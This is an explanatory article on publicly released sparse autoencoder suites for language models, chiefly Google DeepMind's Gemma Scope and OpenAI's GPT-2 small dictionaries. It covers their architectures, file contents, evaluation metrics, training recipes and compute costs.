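# Open releases of pretrained sparse autoencoder suites for language models

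## What a released dictionary contains and how to read its description

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Training produces a dictionary, a list of thousands of directions that should ideally each stand for one concept. Training dictionaries for a whole model is expensive, and Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give that expense as the reason research with them outside industry has stayed limited. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and several other groups have therefore trained dictionaries once and put the weights online for anyone to download. A suite is a set of dictionaries that one group trained in one way, over many layers or sizes of one model family.

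The description that comes with a download can be as short as a folder path. One file in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's suite for its Gemma 2 models, is in the folder `layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71`, and this path includes most of what a user needs to know. Understanding it requires some background on how language models work internally.

### Activations, sites and superposition

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, through a stack of layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, a different decomposition of the same model, numbers these layers from 0 to 25.

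Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Interpretability researchers take this view largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). One can train a dictionary at three sites in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both. Lieberum and colleagues use the name "attention output" slightly loosely. They join the outputs of all the attention heads (the parallel units inside the attention part) before the final linear map, which is one step short of what the layer adds to the stream.

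The obvious way to read an activation vector is one entry at a time, and it mostly fails. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a single neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, demonstrated this in a network small enough to inspect. There, M features f pass through a bottleneck of N numbers, with N smaller than M:

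x = W f

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀ x + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. Suppose that only feature i is present. The readout for another feature j should be zero, but before the bias is added it equals the value of feature i times the overlap (dot product) of the two directions. This error is called interference. If features are sparse, so that few occur at once, the errors seldom add up, and a slightly negative bias followed by ReLU removes the small ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) locates interference in the off-diagonal entries of the matrix WᵀW, which are these overlaps and grow as more features share the same dimensions.

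The toy-model paper claims only that its results suggest large models may work this way. The experimenter chose the toy model's features, but nobody knows a trained network's features beforehand, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, presents SAEs as a way to estimate them from activations. In an early estimate of this kind, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

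### The encoder, the decoder and the activation rule

An SAE has a single hidden layer. The encoder turns an activation vector x with n entries into a list f(x) of M numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

M is the width of the dictionary, and M divided by n is its expansion factor. Each of the M units is a latent. Row i of W_enc, with its bias, works as a detector for latent i, and column i of W_dec is the direction that latent i contributes to the rebuilt vector. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" to distinguish the learned unit from the feature, the concept that the unit is supposed to capture. Many older papers call both features.

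Because M is much larger than n, rebuilding x would be easy if every latent could take part every time. The result would also be useless, since nobody can read a sum of sixteen thousand terms. So the training loss has two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (a penalty on f)

A large λ leaves few latents active but gives a poor reconstruction, and a small λ does the reverse. No setting is correct, so suites often contain several dictionaries for the same layer and width. For example, the file listing of Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the repository for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, includes dictionaries for layer 2 at width 16K that average 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304 active latents per token.

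The releases also differ in σ, the function that determines which latents are active. Early SAEs combined ReLU with an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latent activations. Because this penalty grows with the size of each activation as well as the number of active latents, training lowers the values of latents that should be strongly active. ReLU can also lower strong activations. If a latent receives 0.4 from interference on one token and 3.0 from a real signal on another, a bias low enough to bring the first to zero also lowers the second by at least 0.4.

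TopK SAEs do not need such a penalty because they keep the K largest entries of f and set the rest to zero. The number of active latents is therefore fixed in advance and is the same for every token, even though some tokens may be better represented with more or fewer.

JumpReLU, the rule in Gemma Scope, gives each latent i its own threshold θ_i, which training adjusts:

JumpReLU(z_i) = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

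With a threshold of 0.5, the 0.4 becomes zero and the 3.0 stays 3.0. The penalty is then λ times the number of active latents, whatever their size. A count does not change smoothly as the threshold moves, so ordinary gradient descent has no useful gradient to follow. Lieberum and colleagues use straight-through estimators, which supply an approximate gradient for values near the threshold. They say JumpReLU gives a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than the other rules. It also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

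### Transcoders and crosscoders

Some suites contain objects that look like SAEs in the file but predict something other than their own input. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them as follows.

| Kind | What it reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | The activation at one site | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP |
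| Skip transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP, using latents plus a direct linear path |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers | Those same activations |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The MLP inputs of all layers | The MLP outputs of all layers |

An SAE trained on an MLP's output represents the result of the MLP's computation, whereas a transcoder replaces the computation. This difference matters for studying circuits, the chains of latents that together produce some behaviour. With attention patterns held fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents is linear, which makes it much easier to trace the effect of one on the other.

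The skip version adds one term, so the prediction is W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x. MLPs behave partly like linear maps, and W_skip models that linear part so that the latents can be used for the rest.

Crosscoders address a different problem, which is that one feature may be spread over several layers, so separate SAEs would each capture only part of it. (The term also covers dictionaries that span two different models.) The crosscoders of McDougall and colleagues are "weakly causal", meaning that each latent reads from a single layer and writes to that layer and later ones, so no latent reconstructs an earlier layer from a later one. Cross-layer transcoders extend the transcoder across layers in a similar way. Both require many parameters, because the number grows with the square of the number of layers.

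### L0, FVU and delta loss

Nearly every description includes three numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average. Delta loss is the increase in the language model's next-token prediction loss when x̂ replaces the true activation partway through the model's computation.

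Each of these measures can mislead when read alone. Neuronpedia's page for *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a layer-12 dictionary in the same suite, lists an L0 of about 80 and an explained variance of 0.75, which corresponds to an FVU of about 0.25. The model's loss is 2.94 without the dictionary and 3.05 with it, a delta loss of 0.11, so the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by roughly a tenth on (geometric) average. The page also converts these losses into a score of 0.99, even though the reconstruction misses a quarter of the variance. The score is this high because its baseline is the loss when the activation is removed entirely, 12.44, which is so poor that almost any reconstruction scores well against it.

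A lower delta loss is weak evidence that an MLP dictionary is better than a residual-stream one. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable across the three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because all later layers depend on the stream, while a single attention or MLP output is usually a small fraction of it, so even a large error in that output does limited harm.

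None of these three metrics shows whether the latents mean anything. Both Gemma Scope papers state that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al.), a benchmark of SAEs, found that gains on the usual proxy metrics did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

L0 is also an average over a particular kind of text and a particular model. On Hugging Face, which hosts most of these files, ShayanShamsi's post *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match* describes running a dictionary made for the base version of Gemma 2 9B, with a stated L0 of 68, on the instruction-tuned version, which had further training for chat. Most tokens had between 56 and 155 latents above a cutoff of 1, with many around 100, and the first token had 5,245. Google replied that instruction-tuned models generally have larger activations, which activate more latents. Google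 did not explain the first token's count, but it was probably so high because Gemma Scope's training left out the special token that marks the start of a text, so the dictionary never learned to represent it.

### The layer-20 dictionary, number by number

In `layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71`, layer 20 is the twenty-first layer, because the count starts at zero, and "16k" means 16,384 (2¹⁴) latents, about 7.1 times the length of the activation vector. In the repository name, "2b" is the size of the model, "pt" means the pretrained base version, and "res" means the residual stream. The file contains the parameters of the encoder, the decoder and the JumpReLU rule.

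| Part | Shape | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder matrix W_enc | 2,304 × 16,384 | 37,748,736 |
| Decoder matrix W_dec | 16,384 × 2,304 | 37,748,736 |
| Encoder bias b_enc | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Decoder bias b_dec | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Thresholds θ | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Total | | 75,532,544 |

At 32-bit precision each number takes four bytes, so the dictionary comes to about 302 MB. The two matrices take up nearly all of that, so doubling the width would nearly double the file size.

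An L0 of 71 means that about 0.4% of the latents are active on a typical token, so the average latent fires on about one token in 230. Individual latents differ widely from that average. On Neuronpedia, a website with a page for every latent of this dictionary, latent 1216 has a density of 0.157%, or about one token in 640, and latent 4096 fires on about one token in 1,900.

Model cards, which describe the released files, use some shorthand. Google calls a Gemma Scope dictionary "canonical" if its average L0 is the closest to 100 for its layer and width; the term does not indicate quality. In the *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* card, from its later suite, Google groups dictionaries by target L0 into small (10 to 20), medium (30 to 60) and large (60 to 150), and recommends medium for most tasks. Google warns that some Gemma Scope SAEs have labelling problems or appear twice, and the newer card, for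 the 4-billion-parameter chat model, at one point wrongly lists its SAEs as trained on the 270-million-parameter base model. Where the weights come with a configuration file, it is more reliable than the card.

### What the file can and cannot do

With the dictionary and a copy of Gemma 2 2B, a user can run the model on any text, take the vector that leaves layer 20, and pass it through the encoder. The encoder converts the vector's 2,304 numbers, which are hard to interpret one by one, into around 71 active latents and their strengths. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled activations during training but folded the rescaling into the published parameters, so the encoder accepts the model's raw activations.

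The user can then look up the active latents in Neuronpedia's public demo, which uses this dictionary, according to *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's landing page for the suite. Each latent's page in the demo lists its density, some automatic labels, and the output tokens that its direction makes more or less likely.

The third use is steering, which means changing the model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

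x_new = x + s · d_i

Here d_i is column i of W_dec, and s is a strength the user picks. The columns have length 1, so s is the length of the push. The layer-12 page on Neuronpedia lists the length of the input activations as 149, so a push of 10 at that layer would be about 7% of that length.

The file includes neither the model nor the training text. Google distributes the model under a separate custom licence, while the dictionary is under CC-BY-4.0, which permits reuse with attribution. Gemma Scope's dictionaries of this width were trained on 4 billion tokens from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. Neuronpedia's pages instead use 36,864 excerpts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, from the Pile, a public text collection. A latent for something rare could easily appear inactive in a sample that small. The configuration panel on those pages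 can also be confusing, because it lists the Pile as the dataset with no indication that the training text was different, and gives "relu" as the activation function although it lists the architecture as "jumprelu". Anyone who took "relu" literally and dropped the thresholds would find too many latents active.

The file contains only directions and thresholds, not meanings. The labels on Neuronpedia come from other language models, which base them on where a latent fires, and they vary in quality. Three labels for latent 371 give roughly the same description, citations and web page retrieval dates. For latent 1216, two labels give the phrase "as well as", and a third gives "phrases that reference quantities or metrics in the context of comparisons". The narrower reading is probably right, because the tokens that the latent promotes, including "being", "those" and "several", are plausible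 continuations of "as well as". The labels for latent 4096 are worse, since one describes it as responding to nothing, although its measured density is above zero, and the other two describe it as responding to code. Even a good label applies only to this dictionary, since a wider dictionary trained on the same layer may split the latent into several more specific ones.

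## OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI published in 2019, is tiny by current standards, with twelve layers and an activation vector of 768 numbers. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) developed a method for training very wide TopK dictionaries and applied it to both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. OpenAI did not release the GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents, but it announced a full suite for GPT-2 small in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), along with code and a web viewer for latents from both models.

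### Versions, sites and widths

OpenAI had already published a set of GPT-2 dictionaries, which Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2023) dates to December 2023. The settings below come from that set's README, OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*.

| | December 2023 | 2024 ("v5") |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Hidden neurons of the MLP (3,072 numbers); MLP output | Attention output; residual stream after attention; MLP output; residual stream after the MLP |
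| Layers | All 12 | All 12 |
| Width | 32,768 | 32,768 and 131,072 |
| Sparsity rule | L1 penalty of strength 0.01 | TopK |
| Training tokens | About 64 million | Not stated |
| Dictionaries | 24 | 96 |

The total is therefore 120, although the name "v5" suggests that OpenAI made other versions in between. The count of 96 is based on converted copies hosted by other people, which cover four sites at two widths. One of these, *GPT2-Small-OAI-v5-128k-mlp-out-SAEs*, has a folder for each layer up to 11. It was uploaded by jbloom, the account of Joseph Bloom, who also trained his own GPT-2 dictionaries. The sample code in OpenAI's current README also lists the MLP's hidden neurons as a site, probably a leftover from the first version. Attention output here means the vector that the attention layer adds to the residual stream, which is one step later than the point Gemma Scope uses.

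OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* repository is under the permissive MIT licence. The weights are in OpenAI's cloud storage, and the README has no separate terms for them, so the same licence presumably applies.

The README for version 5 does not give the value of K. It is very probably 32, because Gao and colleagues used K = 32 when they compared the layers of GPT-2 small at width 32,768, and also for a dictionary of 131,072 latents. Anyone can check this by counting the active latents on a few tokens, since TopK keeps the number constant. If K is 32, the average latent is active on one token in 1,024 in the narrower dictionaries and one in 4,096 in the wider ones.

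These dictionaries are very wide for such a small model. Their expansion factors are about 43 and 171, compared with 7.1 for Gemma Scope's 16K dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B. A single 128K dictionary has about 201 million parameters, more than the roughly 124 million in GPT-2 small. At 32-bit precision it occupies about 805 MB, and all 96 files come to about 48 GB.

Neither the paper nor the README gives a token budget or compute figure for the version 5 files. The nearest figure is for the ReLU dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained on layer 8 for comparison. They used eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, or about 51 billion tokens in total, which is 800 times what OpenAI used for the first version. They also found that the number of tokens a GPT-2 dictionary needs to converge grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6, so a 128K dictionary needs about 2.3 times as many as a 32K one.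 Neuronpedia lists OpenWebText as the dataset, but that entry describes Bloom's converted copy and does not establish what OpenAI trained on.

Two details of the code can confuse a new user. First, Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean of each activation vector's entries and scaled the vector to length 1 before encoding it. Google folded its rescaling into the Gemma Scope weights, but OpenAI's encoder returns a second object, `info`, which the decoder takes as an input. This object presumably holds the mean and scale needed to undo the normalisation, so anyone who loads only the matrices would have to handle the normalisation separately. Second, the `normalized_mse` printed by the sample code differs from the paper's measure of the same name. The code divides the error by the squared length of the activation, while the paper's measure, the FVU, divides it by the variance. The squared length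 is on average at least as large as the variance, so the printed number tends to be lower, which makes the reconstruction look better.

### How the recipe keeps latents from dying

Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. TopK makes it easy for latents to die and hard for them to recover, because a latent outside the K largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction and so gets no gradient from the main loss. Its weights stay fixed while the latents that do activate keep improving. The problem grows with width. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in a GPT-2 small dictionary of 2 million. Dead latents waste compute and make the reconstruction substantially worse.

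The first of the recipe's two main parts is the initialization. Gao and colleagues choose the decoder directions at random and set the encoder to the decoder's transpose (W_enc = W_decᵀ), so each latent starts out detecting the same direction it writes. A plausible reason this helps is that a latent's early contributions tend to reduce the error, whereas a latent with unrelated encoder and decoder directions would detect one thing and add another. The two matrices can diverge during training.

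The other part is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains the dead latents on whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct:

e = x − x̂

ê = W_dec z_dead

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

Here e is the error of the normal reconstruction, and z_dead contains the dead latents that respond most strongly to the current token, with every other latent set to zero. For GPT-2 small, the typical settings were 512 dead latents and α = 1/32. The extra term gives dead latents a gradient towards reconstructing e, and a latent that starts to activate normally is no longer counted as dead. The term adds about 10% to the compute, because it reuses the result of the compute-heavy encoder step.

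With these measures, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell, and AuxK removed almost all of them by the end. Even in the 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary, only 7% were dead. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million were alive.

People who download the GPT-2 files should therefore find nearly all the latents alive, but this is a weak standard, since a latent counts as alive if it activates just once in 10 million tokens. The recipe does not by itself explain why TopK did better than older methods, because the competing dictionaries in the paper generally had as few dead latents or fewer. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues kept the number low in those dictionaries by resampling, or giving dead latents new weights at intervals during training.

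### What the evaluations found on GPT-2 small

Most of the GPT-2 tests used the residual stream after layer 8, three quarters of the way through the model, because early dictionaries for the last layer had looked worse. At a width of 32,768, TopK gave a lower reconstruction error than ReLU for the same L0, and about the same error as Gated SAEs, which decide which latents are active separately from estimating how strong they are. At a width of 131,072, TopK had the best trade-off between L0 and delta loss of all the methods.

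Reconstruction error on GPT-2 small fell with dictionary width roughly as a power law with exponent −0.26. Going from 32K to 128K latents should therefore cut the part of the error that width can reduce by about 30%. When Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors, the exponent was −0.04, which implies a cut of only about 5%. This is fairly good evidence that the dictionaries pick up some real structure in the activations, but it does not show that individual latents match human concepts.

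Gao and colleagues also tested the latents themselves in three ways. For the first, they collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a language or telling whether a person is a politician, and measured how well the best single latent predicted each answer. Wider dictionaries generally did better, and the latents did substantially better than individual entries of the residual stream. The tasks reflect the researchers' guesses about which features a model should have, so a dictionary could score badly because it had found other features.

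The second test asked whether a simple text pattern could predict when a latent activates. An automatic method, Neuron to Graph, takes texts that activate the latent, finds the shortest ending of each that still activates it, and replaces the words that don't matter with wildcards. Compared with ReLU dictionaries of the same width and similar L0, the patterns for TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall (the share of real activations they caught) and only slightly lower precision (over 0.9 times). Scores varied widely between latents. One pattern in the paper had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had 0.06 and 0.05. Some of the low scores may be due to the method, which can only express very simple patterns.

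For the third, they removed one latent at a time and measured how many of the model's output scores changed over 16 tokens. The effective share was 10 to 14%. Removing a single entry of the residual stream gave 60%, close to the result for a random vector. Removing a latent therefore has a much narrower effect than removing a raw entry, though a tenth of the vocabulary is still a lot of tokens.

The best number of active latents, K, depends on the test. Text patterns fit best when K is small, while the classification and removal tests improved as K grew, until K approached the 768 dimensions of the activation vector. K = 32 favours latents that are easy to describe. Users cannot raise K much after downloading a TopK dictionary, because it overfits to the value used in training. Allowing slightly more latents helps, but allowing many more makes the reconstruction substantially worse. In the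 Alignment Forum discussion of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a reply apparently by one of the paper's authors recommends training a separate dictionary for each K. The suite offers two widths, but if all its files use K = 32, it offers no choice of K.

Simple text patterns describe latents best in early layers, while later layers do better on the classification and removal tests. Substituting the reconstruction harms the model's predictions more in deeper layers, even in the last two, where reconstruction error falls. Low error is also misleading for the first token of a text. In most layers, its activation is more than ten times as long as the others and has a low relative reconstruction error, but substituting the reconstruction there does more damage than at other positions. Gao and colleagues think later tokens' attention relies on that large vector.

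### Latents that recur

Gao and colleagues inspected the most frequently active latents in several layer-8 dictionaries and found the same few each time. One, active on about 40% of tokens, activates more strongly later in the text, and another, active on about 35%, activates more strongly earlier. A third responds to the first token and a fourth to repetitive text, such as series of dates or chess notation. These last two also activate weakly on many seemingly unrelated tokens, and each always seems to have a partner latent that points in nearly the opposite direction and has no clear meaning. Gao and colleagues suspect an optimisation failure in which the partner cancels the other latent's spurious activations. A user who ranks latents by frequency will probably see these first and could mistake the partners for concepts.

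Many of the rarer latents are easier to understand. One activates when an unexpected token breaks a repeating pattern, and makes further breaks more likely. Another latent tracks nested quotation marks and promotes the tokens that close them. In a 128K dictionary, Gao and colleagues looked for latents that affected particular predictions and quickly found one for profanity. Setting it to negative values greatly reduced swearing in the model's output, though the model could still copy swear words from the prompt.

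### Why GPT-2 small, and what it could not show

Much of GPT-2 small's appeal was its size. It takes up about half a gigabyte and runs on an ordinary laptop, so a student can load the model and a dictionary together. Experiments on it also took little enough compute for Gao and colleagues to try many variants of their method, including in their tests of dead latents and encoder initialisation.

Researchers had traced some of GPT-2 small's circuits by hand. The best known one lets the model finish a sentence about two people with the right name. Known circuits can be used to check a dictionary, which should contain latents for the quantities those circuits compute. Gao and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues that evaluates dictionaries in this way, but did not include such a test among their own. OpenAI's dictionaries can also be compared with independent ones for the same model,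 because Neuronpedia hosts them alongside sets by Bloom and by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

The model's small size also limited what anyone could learn from its dictionaries. GPT-2 small is a base model not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, so its dictionaries cannot contain latents for how a chat assistant does those things. Gao and colleagues tended to find more complex features in GPT-4, including some that activate for the same concept in several languages and some for technical concepts such as algebraic rings. They also found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error at a fixed K, so the width that suits GPT-2 small is a poor guide to the width a modern model needs.

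All of the paper's dictionaries were trained on texts of only 64 tokens, although GPT-2 accepts 1,024. Reconstruction was harder for later tokens even within those 64, so results on a full page of text should be read with some caution. The 2024 suite is also a poor fit for circuit research because it has no transcoders, and another reply in the Alignment Forum discussion, also apparently by one of the paper's authors, says residual-stream dictionaries are not exactly the right thing for finding circuits.

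OpenAI last changed the repository's code in July 2024, according to a March 2025 index entry for OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024), but the weights are still easy to get. Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* has a copy in the format of SAELens, a widely used library for loading dictionaries. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024) was still online in 2026, with pages for individual latents. Their availability is not evidence of how many papers from 2025 and 2026 use the dictionaries.

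## Gemma Scope: every layer of Gemma 2

OpenAI's suite covered every layer of a model from 2019. Research on newer models had mostly used dictionaries for the residual stream at a single layer, which is not enough to trace a circuit through the whole model. Lieberum and colleagues therefore trained dictionaries at all three sites in every layer of two modern models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In July 2024 Google DeepMind offered early access to the 9B dictionaries in the post that introduced JumpReLU. The full release came on 31 July, and the technical report followed in August.

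### What the suite covers

| Model | Where | Width | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | All 26 layers, three sites | 16K and 65K | 4 and 8 billion |
| 2B base | Residual stream, layer 12 | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K | 8 billion |
| 2B base | Residual stream, layers 5, 12, 19 | 1M | 16 billion |
| 2B base | All 26 MLPs (transcoders) | 16K | 4 billion |
| 9B base | All 42 layers, three sites | 16K and 131K | 4 and 8 billion |
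| 9B base | Residual stream, layer 20 | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K | 8 billion |
| 9B base | Residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 1M | 16 billion |
| 27B base | Residual stream, layers 10, 22, 34 of 46 | 131K | 8 billion |
| 9B instruction-tuned | Residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 16K and 131K | 4 and 8 billion |

The dictionaries in the single-layer rows, together with the 16K and 65K or 131K files for the same layer, provide a range of widths from 16K to 524K for studying how latents change as a dictionary grows. Google says the residual stream repositories also include some experimental dictionaries of token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer.

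Lieberum and colleagues report more than 400 dictionaries in the main release, more than 2,000 in total, and more than 30 million latents. The two dictionary counts are consistent, because only the larger one counts each sparsity level separately. Three sites and two widths in every layer give 156 combinations for the 2B model and 252 for the 9B, or 408 together, and the rest of the table adds another 49. With more than 2,000 dictionaries in total, each of these 457 combinations of model, layer, site and width has four or five sparsity levels on average.

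The latent count includes only one sparsity level per combination. Counted this way, the 408 dictionaries have about 25 million latents, and the six with a million each bring the total past 30 million. Lieberum and colleagues note that many latents probably overlap, so the suite contains fewer than 30 million distinct concepts. Together, one file per combination would contain a little over 200 billion parameters and take up about 0.9 TB.

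The weights are in nine repositories on Hugging Face, under the CC-BY-4.0 licence. Lieberum and colleagues link to tutorials on loading the dictionaries and training JumpReLU ones, and to Mishax, the internal tool they used to read activations from Gemma 2.

### From text to a trained dictionary

The team first ran Gemma 2 over text and collected the activation vector of every token at every site. They discarded the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and the padding that fills empty positions.

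Lieberum and colleagues then shuffled the vectors in buckets of about a million. Tokens from the same document have related activations, so without shuffling a training batch might cover only a few topics. They guess that perfectly shuffling the whole dataset would not improve the results much, though they did not check this systematically.

The shuffled vectors went to disk at 32-bit precision, in files of 10 to 20 GiB. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a gigabyte. A TiB is 1,024 GiB, and a PiB is 1,024 TiB.)

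Reading the data back fast enough was difficult. A language model trains on tokens, which are single integers, but a dictionary trains on vectors with thousands of entries. Each of its training steps is also short. For Gemma 2 9B, a batch of 4,096 vectors is about 59 MB. A trainer that processes one batch every 45 milliseconds needs about 1.2 GiB per second, which fits the report's figure of more than 1 GiB per second. Separate trainers for each width and sparsity level would multiply this demand, even though they all need the same data.

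The team therefore set up servers that several trainers could share. Each server read its own slice of the dataset and kept a buffer of batches in memory, replacing the oldest with new ones as trainers requested batches. Each trainer recorded which batches it had processed, so one that crashed or fell behind could pick up the missing ones when the servers went through the data again. With this setup, two dictionaries for the same site may have seen somewhat different data, or the same data in a different order, so a comparison of two widths also includes the effect of this small difference.

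The training recipe was nearly the same for every autoencoder. The length of activation vectors can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so the team divided the vectors at each site by a constant that made their mean squared length 1. This let them use one learning rate (7 × 10⁻⁵) for every run and made sparsity penalty settings easier to reuse across sites. The batch size was 4,096, so runs of 4, 8 and 16 billion tokens took about 1, 2 and 4 million steps. As in OpenAI's recipe, the encoder started as the transpose of the decoder. The sparsity penalty rose from zero to full strength over the first 10,000 steps, presumably so that latents could become useful before the penalty began to switch them off.

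The team divided training among chips according to dictionary width. For 16K dictionaries, each chip held a full copy and processed part of the batch. For wider ones, each chip held a share of the latents, because chips with full copies would have to exchange all their gradients at every step, which is slow for a large dictionary.

### Why the team stored 20 PiB of activations

The activation vector of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) states in its summary of the Gemma 2 models. Eight billion of these vectors take up

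8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes ≈ 104 TiB

for one site in one layer. Lieberum and colleagues round this to 100 TiB and give about 17 PiB for all sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models. The dictionaries that needed 16 billion tokens, the 27B model and a reserve of extra tokens brought the total to about 20 PiB, enough to fill more than 1,100 hard drives of 20 TB.

The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. A rough count of operations suggests why regenerating them is so expensive. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Running all of Gemma 2 9B on one token thus takes about 18 billion operations, while training on the resulting vector takes about 5.6 billion for a 131K dictionary and 0.7 billion for a 16K one. A team that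 ran the model again for every dictionary would use most of its compute to produce the same activations repeatedly. Stopping the model at a middle layer, if that were the layer needed, would save only half of the operations used to run it.

The team could also have run the model once and trained all the dictionaries at the same time, without saving the activations. They would have had to choose every width and sparsity setting beforehand, but they wanted to be able to try different sparsity penalties and retrain dictionaries at any time. They accept that generating activations on the fly is better when the settings are known in advance, disk space is limited, or disks are too slow.

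Later work suggests that Gemma Scope needed less than its 20 PiB of stored activations. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) kept the number of training steps fixed and varied the number of distinct activations, repeating smaller sets more often. Most of their tests used layer 15 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Explained variance (1 minus FVU) rose quickly as the set grew, then levelled off. In the longest runs, of 1.28 billion tokens, it came within 0.005 of its best value with 20 million distinct activations for a 16K dictionary and 160 million for a 128K one, so repeating activations reduced storage by up to 64 times and up to 8 times, respectively. Explained variance levelled off in the same way for JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries.

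The point of levelling off hardly moved with longer training. If this also held for Gemma 2 at 8 billion tokens, 320 million activations might be enough for a 131K dictionary, and one site would need about 4 TiB of storage instead of 104. This is a considerable extrapolation, since the longest runs used less than a sixth as many tokens. Explained variance may also be too forgiving a measure for rare features, because missing a few of them would barely change the average. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about 80 times in Gemma Scope's data but only about three times in the smaller set. Koriagin and colleagues point out that replay cannot introduce a feature that the stored activations lack.

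### The compute

On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, one batch for a 131K dictionary takes 45 milliseconds. The whole training run therefore takes

(8 × 10⁹ ÷ 4,096) × 0.045 s ≈ 87,900 s ≈ 24 hours

Many research groups can afford a day on eight chips to train one dictionary, but the suite is expensive because it contains so many. Gemma 2 9B has 126 combinations of layer and site, each with perhaps four or five sparsity levels at this width. One eight-chip machine would need roughly a year and a half to train these dictionaries alone. The team trained some of the others, especially the widest, on newer TPUv5p chips.

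Lieberum and colleagues estimate that Gemma Scope took over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Their announcement puts it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute Google used to generate that model's training targets with a larger model. The two comparisons agree. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, GPT-3 (175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens) took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B, trained on 8 trillion tokens, took about 4.3 × 10²³, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²².

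By the same rule, training the released dictionaries took about 5 × 10²² operations, assuming four or five sparsity levels for every row of the coverage table. Most of the compute therefore probably went into dictionaries that anyone can now download. The 131K dictionaries of the 9B model account for nearly half of the estimated operations, and the million-latent dictionaries account for another 30%, although they cover only six combinations.

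### How the dictionaries perform

Delta loss is highest on the residual stream, so a user who replaces the stream with its reconstruction should first check that the model can still do the task. The attention SAEs take the concatenated outputs of the heads as input. In Gemma 2 2B, this input has 2,048 entries (eight heads of 256 each), while the residual stream has 2,304.

The kind of text also affects accuracy. Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on several parts of the Pile, using 65K dictionaries for the 2B model and 131K ones for the 9B. The dictionaries did best on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of exercises with very formulaic wording. They did worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages, probably because the training text was mostly English. This seriously limits their use for studying how Gemma handles other languages, since the model may represent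 a concept in Finnish even if the dictionary has no latent for it.

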